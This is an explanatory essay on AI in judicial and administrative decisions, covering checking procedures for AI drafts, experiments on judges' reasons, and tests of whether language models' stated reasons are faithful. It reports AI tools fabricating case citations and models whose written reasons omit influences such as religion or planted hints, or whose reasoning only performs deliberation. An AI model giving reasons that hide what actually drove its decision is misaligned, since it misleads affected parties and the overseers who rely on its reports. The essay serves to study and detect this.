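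The disclosure also fits poorly with the department's stated policy. In its *Question Period Note* on AI and automation in immigration decisions, IRCC states that it does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". After the refusal became public, the department still maintained that officers may not use them when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. In the same article, an immigration lawyer cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé applied for permanent residence, so the figure may not describe her case, but it suggests that an application "verified by an officer" can have received only a very brief review.

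A more useful note would state what the officer checked and against which document, for example "I compared the job duties with the employer's letter of 3 March". An officer would hesitate to sign that without opening the letter.

If the department had not reopened the file, Adé could have gone to the Federal Court without having to prove how the false duties got into the letter. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) shows that the court asks whether the reasons address the evidence in the record, and that objecting only to the software is not enough.

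### A checking procedure

The checks work best in this order, with the quick ones first:

1. List every citation, quotation and factual statement in the draft. Include authorities without a citation, such as "courts have consistently held".
2. Look up each authority in an official or established database, make sure that the name, number, court and date all match, and save a copy.
3. Search the copy for any words the draft quotes, and check whose words they are. They may come from a dissent, or from a summary of what one party argued.
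4. Read the relevant passage and note the paragraph that supports the point. Confirm the outcome of the case, and that the authority was in force on the relevant date.
5. Find each fact in the record and note the page. Include names, dates and anything the draft quotes from a party.
6. Send every fault back to the adjudicator, who must decide whether the result still follows without the false material.
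7. Check any new text in the same way, and release the ruling only when the list is complete.

Ordinary software can do the lookups and text searches in seconds, but the copies of the decisions must come from the database itself. *National* reports that David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, asks lawyers for the full text of the decisions they cite, which stops anyone who has only a case name and number. But the full text can also be invented, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023 in which lawyers submitted entire judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

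The system that wrote a draft should not also approve it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a US lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and imposed a $1,000 fine.

Reading the cited authorities is the slowest part of the check. At five minutes per authority, an opinion with 30 citations takes two and a half hours. A public body that doesn't have time to do this for every ruling should at least read the authorities that support the decisive points and trace the facts those points depend on. Grant's distinction between a harmless slip and an error on the pivotal question is a sensible guide to which points are decisive.

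The refusal letter in the postcode example would pass even the full procedure, because the time limit it cites is real and its dates match the file. But accurate citations do not show that the cited grounds caused the decision.

### Who should answer for the check

Clerks and software can do most of the checking, but the adjudicator who signs the ruling should answer for it. The US federal courts' interim guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool generates and reminds them that they are accountable for the work (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Grassley argued in a speech that a judge cannot blame an intern, just as a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). If a system issues rulings that nobody signs, the authority should name an official who answers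 for them.

At present, the parties do much of the checking. Opposing lawyers caught the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi, Shahid caught them in Georgia, and Adé recognised that the job was not hers. In each case, the ruling had already gone out. People without a lawyer can often spot a false statement about their own lives, but very few would recognise an invented precedent.

A bill in New York would make some of these failures judicial misconduct. Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that S.10741, introduced by State Senator Michelle Hinchey, covers judges who knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in their rulings. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct, despite the article's title. The bill also exempts good-faith interpretation, immaterial clerical errors and other immaterial errors that a judge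 can fix quickly without harm. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider the number of fabrications and how much they mattered.

The word "recklessly" matters because few judges would knowingly cite a case that does not exist. A judge who signs an AI draft without looking up any of its citations could well be reckless, and a completed checklist would be good evidence that a judge was not. But the bill, as reported, concerns judges and legal authority, so it would not cover four invented witnesses in a court order, or an immigration officer who approves a stranger's job description.

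## Using human judges as the comparison

A ruling with real citations and accurate facts can still rest on grounds that the opinion leaves out, whether the judge is a human or an AI system. Before demanding faithful reasons from an AI adjudicator, we should know whether human judges give them. Several experiments have tested this with serving judges.

### One appeal, two defendants

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal and write brief reasons. They adapted the appeal from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom a UN tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes in Bosnia. The only legal question was whether help counts as aiding war crimes if the helper did not direct it specifically at those crimes.

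The researchers randomly varied whether the judges received an earlier decision favouring the defence or the prosecution, and which of two defendants they read about. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) describes both defendants in detail. One was a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The other was a Serb nationalist who publicly mocked the tribunal. The differences between the defendants might affect a sentence, but they have no bearing on guilt.

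The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points, or about seven judges in a group of sixteen. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Some of those opinions were therefore almost certainly rationalizations, though nobody can say which, because any one judge might have decided the same way for the other defendant.

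When Spamann and colleagues extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the Americans, the gap between the defendants fell to nine points, which chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. If the American gap stayed near 45 points, it accounts for about half of those nine. In a different experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no sympathy effect, so sympathy evidently matters in some cases and not in others.

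The weak effect of precedent replicated better. Neither precedent in the American experiment was binding, so a judge could lawfully have ignored it. In the other six countries, the researchers therefore added a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's real decision to acquit Perišić on the same facts, with the names changed. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent favoured the prosecution. Even among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the gap was only 11 percentage points and could still have been due to chance.

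Chinese judges showed the opposite mismatch. They are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in past surveys most said that precedent played little or no role. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to influence them significantly, although they rarely mentioned it. Similarly, if an authority forbids its drafting tool to mention an applicant's nationality, nationality could still influence the decisions without appearing in the stated reasons.

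### What people know about their own reasons

Judges can leave out the real cause of a decision without lying. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) summarises psychological research suggesting that people may lack direct access to the processes that shape their judgments. In some experiments, researchers secretly swapped what people had chosen, and the participants still gave convincing reasons for the choice. In the best-known version, people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, are secretly handed the other photograph, and often explain what they liked about the face they had rejected.

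A judge who has just upheld a conviction is in a similar position. The judge knows the result and the legal arguments for it, and can easily mistake the best argument for the one that decided the case. Wang notes that people's reports about their own thinking can still be useful data, but only given assumptions about how people produce them. Asking a judge whether the defendant's attitude decided the case would therefore settle little.

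Judges probably do sometimes know that their stated reasons are not their real ones. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, write that judges rarely reveal their real reasoning when something they know they should ignore has influenced them. Their experiments with Chinese judges showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision, so legal training may make a rationalization harder to spot.

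### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

If written reasons are such a poor guide to what caused a decision, their main value may be how writing them affects the writer. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this on 145 judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. In the case they were given, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle and caused one man's death. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and to set a sentence.

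Half the judges also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with. This information was legally irrelevant to the self-defence question. Some judges decided at once, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence with the bribe | Average sentence without it | Difference |
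|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three quarters, but so did the one-minute wait. Liu concludes that writing probably works by making judges deliberate. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64%, compared with 72% for those who decided at once.

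In a second case, involving theft, some judges learned that the defendant had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. Knowing this added roughly a year to the sentence under all three procedures. So writing reasons seems to have weakened the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one.

The evidence is promising but limited. Each group had about 24 judges, and the reduction was only marginally significant. The effect on verdicts was also less clear than the effect on sentences. Among judges who waited one minute, those who knew about the bribe still convicted about 14 percentage points more often than those who did not, almost the same gap as among judges who decided immediately.

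The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as some judges delegate opinions to law clerks. Delegation reinforced their biases. A judge who tells an AI to "dismiss the claim and write reasons" is delegating in much the same way. Liu did not test AI drafting, but the result is a good reason to expect that it would also reinforce bias.

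Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, suggest that a duty to give reasons might discipline judges both through the act of writing and through accountability for the written text. If AI does the drafting, only accountability remains, and it is not clear that this is enough. In another of Liu's experiments, telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions had no detectable effect, though judges would probably be more concerned about review by an appeal court.

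A court that uses a drafting tool could keep some of the benefit of writing reasons by having the judge write the decisive ground in two or three sentences before seeing any draft. A compulsory pause might improve the decision as much, but it would leave no written record to compare with the final opinion.

### The same appeal on a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, varying the precedent and the defendant as in the original experiment. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant did not, the opposite of the result with the federal judges. The model behaved more like the 91 students from elite US law schools who had decided the case in Spamann and Klöhn's (2024) *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The students' decisions also depended on the law rather than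 on sympathy.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like the judges. They report that they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

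They suggest that this may be a weakness, because experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, and part of their skill may be knowing when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust. That is plausible in general but unconvincing for this appeal, where the judges departed from the law by treating a remorseful Croat and a hostile Serb differently on a question of guilt. Few people would think a benefits officer wise for deciding eligibility differently for polite and rude applicants.

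But GPT-4o's response to precedent is not clearly a strength either. The precedent that favoured the defence defined aiding and abetting only in passing, so a careful lawyer could have given it little weight. The case may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, because the real Perišić judgments were public and controversial long before OpenAI trained the model.

Newer models have followed the law even more consistently. In a later experiment, GPT-5 decided the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had used. The governing law was either a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, or a standard, which leaves more to judgment. GPT-5 made no legal errors under either. The human judges made errors even under the rule. Posner nevertheless argued in a lecture that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to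 Human Ones?*

Sentencing research also favours the models, but the evidence is weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, but a program that gave every defendant in a case the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even if all the judges were too harsh.

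These experiments show which of the varied features changed the results. GPT-4o did better than the judges on that limited point, because it dismissed the defendant's attitude as irrelevant and the attitude did not affect its decisions. But the experiments reveal little about the rest of the model's reasons, because Posner and Saran varied only two features. Something else in the file, such as the order of the briefs, could have affected the decisions without appearing in the opinion. Detecting such an influence takes separate tests of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful.

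### Who has to author the reasons

Some lawyers would object to an AI adjudicator even if its reasons were perfectly faithful. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a ruling a judicial act. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. De Oliveira would allow AI to support the decision but not to replace the judge's reasoning.

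De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems cannot supply such a justification because they produce correlations, not reasons specific to a case. This objection applies better to a risk score than to a modern language model, which can discuss an applicant's hospital certificate line by line. If the requirement of authorship means that the judge must write the text, it would also rule out the many opinions that law clerks draft and everyone accepts as binding. The requirement that a judge be able to defend the reasons is much more convincing, because a judge who cannot explain why the certificate was insufficient has not really decided that point, whoever wrote the paragraph.

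Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, relies on this duty to defend. His example is a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used during much of the 2010s to search childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. Dual nationality, among other characteristics, raised a family's risk score. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the system had flagged each one, so they could not have defended its reasoning. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

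In South Africa, Judge Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court discussed the courts' use of AI in a separate concurring judgment in *FJL v TGO* (2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), she stressed that the judiciary should govern how courts develop, buy and use AI systems, so that human oversight and independent judicial reasoning remain central. Her concern is partly about the courts' independence from government, since a department that chose and configured the tool that drafts judgments could influence the courts without contacting a judge.

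Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, treats thinking about a case as a duty that officials cannot delegate. One of his examples is Nevada's plan to have a Google AI service recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation. His best authority is the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider submissions about a sacred site but relied on a summary. The judges held that the minister had to know what the submissions said. By that standard, a referee who reads only an AI system's account of the hearing has not considered the claim.

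Pasquale rejects the comparison between AI systems and law clerks, because a clerk has experience of the world and can understand what losing a case means to someone. This is a fair reason to want a person involved, but it does not show that the machine's argument is wrong. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as a fishing licence, provided people can appeal to a human. He also admits that it may be very difficult to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments.

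*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) explores a middle position, in which a language model helps produce the opinion but the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Whether this satisfies the critics depends on what the judge does in practice. A judge who writes the decisive ground and then edits the draft has kept control, but one who signs after five minutes probably hasn't.

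In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh argues that it should not matter whether a human or an AI system wrote a judicial opinion. He would judge an AI system by comparing its results with those of average human judges. In his proposed test, the system and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses them without knowing who wrote which. If the system's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's, it is good enough to decide cases. Volokh asks how we could keep finding its judgments correct and still call it bad at judging.

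Volokh's argument is hard to rebut on questions of pure law, where experts can assess all the reasoning from the written decision. It is much weaker when the law leaves discretion. The letter refusing the late unemployment claim would persuade most experts, who would never learn that the system would have accepted the same claim from an applicant across the river. A panel could discover this only by comparing many decisions, which a case-by-case test of persuasiveness does not require. Volokh does propose separate tests for prejudice and fact-finding, and an authority adopting his approach should treat them as essential.

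### Whether reasons must be sincere

Reasons are *sincere* if the person giving them believes them. Sincere reasons can still be unfaithful. The official who signed the refusal letter in the postcode example was sincere, but the letter was a rationalization. The judges in the war crimes experiment may have been sincere too.

A duty to give reasons can work against the sincerity we usually expect from judges. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, cited in Liu's dissertation, suggests that it can induce insincere opinions and lead to criticism and distrust of the courts. For example, a judge who is moved by a tenant's story but knows that hardship is legally irrelevant has to write about something else. A judge on a panel may also sign a colleague's argument to secure a majority for the result. Without a duty to give reasons, neither judge would have to write a misleading account.

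Silence would not be better than an insincere opinion, which still gives the losing party something to test. Sometimes the judge also finds that the opinion "won't write", as lawyers say when they can't justify the planned result on paper. But since a judge can give reasons without being sincere, a duty to give reasons is separate from a duty to be candid, and courts rarely have a way to enforce the second.

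Volokh thinks sincerity does not apply to an AI judge, because it has no "real views" to conceal. Its task would be to find the result it can support with the most persuasive opinion and publish that opinion, whether or not the opinion describes the AI's internal process. He thinks people are similar in this way, since they often cannot tell why they reached a judgment either.

If a system actually compared the best opinion for each side and chose the more persuasive one, the arguments would at least help produce the result. They don't in the usual practice, which is to fix the result first and then ask for an opinion to match. In either case, it is more useful for an authority to ask whether the stated grounds affected the result, which can be tested, than whether the system believes its opinion.

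### Where the rule for AI would be stricter

Several of the demands that people make of AI adjudicators go beyond what the law asks of human ones.

| Demand | Does the law usually ask this of people? |
|---|---|
| Give grounds that support the result and answer the decisive arguments | Yes |
| Give written reasons for every significant ruling | No, juries and some courts give none |
| Show that the stated grounds produced the result | No |
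| Decide the same case again with one feature changed | No |
| Have the responsible person write the reasons | No, clerks may draft them |

The best argument for a stricter rule is that an AI system is much easier to test than a judge. An authority can run one benefit file a thousand times with different postcodes, and each run starts without any memory of the last, whereas a judge would remember the file. Spamann and Klöhn needed 32 judges for a single case and still could not say which of them the defendant had influenced. The law may have accepted untested reasons from judges largely because nobody could test them, a justification that does not apply to AI systems.

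A judge who dislikes rude defendants affects the cases in one courtroom, and a colleague may have a different weakness, whereas a system that reacts to postcodes can do so in every office that uses it. Volokh also points out that an AI judge has no character or record of service that might lead people to trust it, so trust in it has to rest entirely on its written justifications. He therefore expects AI judges to explain themselves more often than human judges do.

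The best argument against holding AI systems to a stricter rule than human officials is that the rule can keep a worse decision-maker in place. Suppose irrelevant facts change the outcome in 2% of an AI system's rulings and in 10% of rulings by the officials it would replace. In 100,000 cases, the system would decide 2,000 on irrelevant facts and the officials 10,000. An authority that rejected the system because its stated reasons did not always match the real causes of its decisions would leave 8,000 more people with a decision that depended on an irrelevant fact. Those people would get no better explanation, since the officials' letters would not mention the real cause either.

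This argument is strong only if somebody has measured both error rates, and very few authorities have measured how often their officials err. It also treats all errors alike. If the officials' errors are spread roughly at random while the system's 2% all affect people in one poor district, the system may be more unjust despite its lower error rate.

A sensible rule would set the same standard for what human and machine reasons must contain, but require more testing of machines. Requiring a human to write every sentence is harder to justify, because it is expensive and a signature does not prove that the signer thought about the case. But for rulings that take away someone's liberty, home or main income, a person should write the decisive ground before seeing the system's draft and be able to defend it when challenged. An authority should consider the human error rate when deciding whether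 to adopt a system, but should not use that rate to excuse a fault it has already found. For example, if tests show that postcodes change the results, the authority should correct the system even if its officials used to do worse.

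## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the decision

An authority can test whether an AI system's stated reasons are faithful by rerunning the system on the same file any number of times. Reasons are unfaithful if they include a ground that made no difference to the result or omit one that did. The letter refusing the late unemployment claim gives unfaithful reasons because it omits the postcode, which affected the result.

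*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. The reasoning does not have to report every internal computation.

Researchers mainly use four tests, which need different degrees of access to the system.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal | Access needed |
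|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Changes one fact in the file | An influence that the reasons omit | Permission to run the system |
| Planted hint | Adds a known improper influence | Whether the reasons mention it | Permission to run the system |
| Altered reasoning | Cuts or edits the written reasoning | Whether the result depends on that text | The full written reasoning and control over it |
| Internal reading | Measures the model's internal activity | Whether the model settled on a result before writing its reasoning | The model's internal numbers |

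### The swap test

A swap test decides the same case twice with one feature changed:

1. Collect a set of realistic files and choose a feature that should not matter, such as religion.
2. Make two versions of each file that differ only in that feature.
3. Run the system on both versions and save the results and the reasons.
4. Count the pairs with different results, and note which version did better.
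5. Check whether the reasons in those pairs cite the feature.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this procedure for seven models and three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. A language model read a few sample files and proposed features that might matter, and software then produced the paired versions. The researchers reported a feature as a hidden influence only if it shifted the results more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs with different results.

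In the loan task, with 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions of an application. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either decision would look adequate to someone who read only that one.

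Most of the hidden influences shifted results by two to six points. Every influence involving gender favoured women, and every one involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities, so an authority that checks only for the prejudice it expects could miss the actual one. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the figures may not hold for them.

A model that often mentions a feature may still be influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a disclaimer as a mention, so their method would not report the influence as hidden even if demographics changed the result. An applicant who reads "nationality played no part in this decision" would be misled if it did.

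The swap test's main weakness is that it covers only the features someone thought to vary. It is also hard to change one feature alone. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features, mostly because the paired versions would have differed in some other way. The method found 85% of the biases that the researchers hid in a model's instructions.

The order in which two parties' arguments appear should not affect the decision either. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case. Language models wrote each side's arguments, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up.

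The lowest of these figures may be mostly noise. Reversing the order changed the result of one Gemini 3.1 Pro set-up in 11% of trials, but that set-up gave its usual answer only 92% of the time when shown no arguments. Two runs that each depart from the usual answer 8% of the time can disagree in up to 15% of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the order may have had no effect. For one Claude Sonnet 4.5 set-up, reversing the order changed 18% of results, which is hard to explain as noise because the same calculation gives a maximum of about 6%.

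Suttle and Lillis also measured how much the choice of advocate mattered. When the strongest AI advocate faced the weakest, with sides assigned at random, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. A judge ought to respond to better arguments, so this is not necessarily a fault. But giving the advocates a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made helped them only slightly, so style may account for much of the difference. An AI judge could therefore rule for the landlord because the landlord had the better drafting tool, while its opinion gives the strength of the landlord's case as the reason.

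They also noticed that a model occasionally named a winner on its last line who contradicted the reasoning above it. An authority can catch this kind of unfaithfulness just by reading the whole ruling.

### Four hundred pairs that differ in nationality

Suppose a tribunal uses an AI system to decide housing benefit claims under a statute that makes nationality irrelevant. A tester prepares 400 pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality. The system's decisions differ in 24 pairs, or 6%.

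Nationality may not have caused all 24 differences. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different results on different runs. The tester therefore also runs 400 files twice without changing anything, and the results differ in 10 pairs.

| Comparison | Pairs | Different results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality changed | 400 | 24 | 6.0% |
| Nothing changed | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
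| Excess | | 14 | 3.5 points |

Nationality changes the result in an estimated 3.5% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 6.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. In 100,000 rulings, nationality would change about 3,500 results, and plausibly anywhere from 700 to 6,300.

The tester should then check which nationality benefits. Random differences should favour each about equally. If 18 of the 24 favour one nationality and six favour the other, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use. The favoured nationality would win 12 more of the 400 cases, or three percentage points more. An even split of 12 to 12 would mean neither nationality does better overall, but nationality could still be helping claimants in one type of case and harming them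 in another.

Next, the tester reads the reasons in the 24 pairs and finds three pairs in which a ruling cites nationality as a ground. A ruling that merely introduces "the claimant, a Portuguese citizen" does not count. About ten of the 24 pairs probably differ only by chance, though nobody can tell which ten, and nationality changed the decision in the other 14 or so. Even if all three citations fall among those 14, the reasons in the remaining 11 don't mention nationality as a ground. The reasons therefore omit a real cause in at least about 79% of the affected pairs.

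Now suppose the developer repairs the system and a new test of 400 pairs finds no differences at all. The true rate may still be above zero. If nationality changes the result in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent pairs show no difference is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably plausible is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

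Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Pairs tested with no differences | Highest plausible rate | Affected rulings per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 750 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A clean test also covers only the nationalities, types of file and version of the system that the tester used.

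Some authorities will set the software to pick the most probable word every time. Identical runs will then nearly always agree, but a trivial edit can still change the result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that minor rewording could change a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. The tester should therefore add a third comparison in which the edit is equally small but meaningless, such as a new file number.

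The tester must also decide how much of the file to change. Changing only the nationality line may make the file implausible, with a Norwegian claimant who was born in Lagos and needs a Yoruba interpreter, but if the birthplace and language change too, the test no longer isolates nationality. It is safest to run both versions.

### Planting a hint

A swap test can show that a feature mattered, but the tester has to estimate how many of the differences in the model's answers it caused. Planting a hint largely avoids this problem. The tester asks a question with a known answer, then asks it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint is almost certainly the cause, and the tester can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

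In early tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option in every example question was in the same position. The models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for two newer models. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

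Later results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint influenced, the share that disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted disclosure better than its size did.

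Young also searched the texts for keywords and found that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, compared with 28.6% for the final answers. This is a serious problem for a duty to give reasons, because the published ruling corresponds to the final answer, and a party who receives only the ruling would miss most of the influences that the written reasoning discloses. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just have learned to write short answers.

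These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A tribunal should therefore give little weight to a vendor's claim that its model discloses 80% of hints and a competitor's only 72%.

The newest commercial models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of the written reasoning, so the models could have mentioned the hints in the full text.

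Disclosure also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If rulings follow the same pattern, reasons are least likely to disclose an improper influence when it favours a result the law would support anyway, as the postcode does in the benefit case.

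Developers can train models to disclose more. *CRoS* (2026) describes one such method and gives the example of a number sequence whose next term was 1, with a planted hint that it was 0. All seven models compared switched to 0. The one trained with the new method let readers see why, writing that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer".

This training may not carry over to influences that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points on hint tests but by only two points on more general questions. A drafting tool could therefore disclose every planted hint and still never mention that a postcode influenced its draft. Barez and colleagues point out that a low disclosure rate is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate does not show that the reasoning includes every important cause.

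### Cutting or altering the written reasoning

A tester can also edit the written reasoning and see whether the decision changes. In the benefit case, the tester could change "34 days" to "24 days" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the count matters, the model should now accept the claim, or at least correct the number. If it still refuses the claim without mentioning the discrepancy, the count probably didn't affect the decision.

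In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at successive points and made each model answer immediately. A second model read the same partial text and tried to identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. The researchers called the reasoning *performative* when the forced answer already matched the model's final answer, right or wrong, but the second model could not yet identify that answer from the text. In these cases, the model had settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not.

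Easy questions produced much more of this than hard ones. The researchers measured the gap between the rates at which the forced answers and the reader's answers improved, with zero meaning that the rates were the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.505 on a general knowledge test and 0.010 on a test of graduate-level science. The difference between the tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185. On the hard questions, the forced answers at first matched the models' final answers about as often as guesses would, and matched them more often as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the models needed the reasoning.

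This is the best evidence in favour of written reasoning, and other work supports it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Von Arx, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where their internal confidence had shifted substantially. So a sentence like "wait, the deadline runs from the notice, not the dismissal" probably reflects a real change in the model's confidence. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend assessing faithfulness task by task.

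A model probably needs written reasoning to calculate a benefit entitlement across several overlapping periods of employment, but it can decide that a short hospital stay is a weak excuse as soon as it has read the file. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be most informative about calculations and chains of rules, which an official can check independently anyway, and least informative about discretionary decisions, where hidden causes do the most harm.

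A model's written reasoning can be necessary for its decision and still omit something that affected it. For example, a model might need to write out the dates but also be influenced by the postcode without mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, with a similar model without that training. They found the same number of hidden influences on loan decisions in both.

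The test can also understate or overstate how much a result depends on the stated reasoning. A model may have memorized that the square root of 144 is 12, so deleting "12 × 12 = 144" from its reasoning changes nothing, even if it would normally have used that line. Or an edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model gives an odd answer for that reason alone. The test works only on text that comes before the result, so it cannot be applied to an opinion that the system wrote after deciding.

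### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model processes a file, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that predicts the model's eventual answer from those numbers. If a probe predicts a refusal before the model has written any of its reasoning, that reasoning may have had little effect on the decision.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for the simple choice of whether a model would call an outside tool. In some cases their probe predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Prediction alone does not show that the early signal caused the choice, so they also pushed the model's internal numbers towards the opposite decision. This changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed,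 the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

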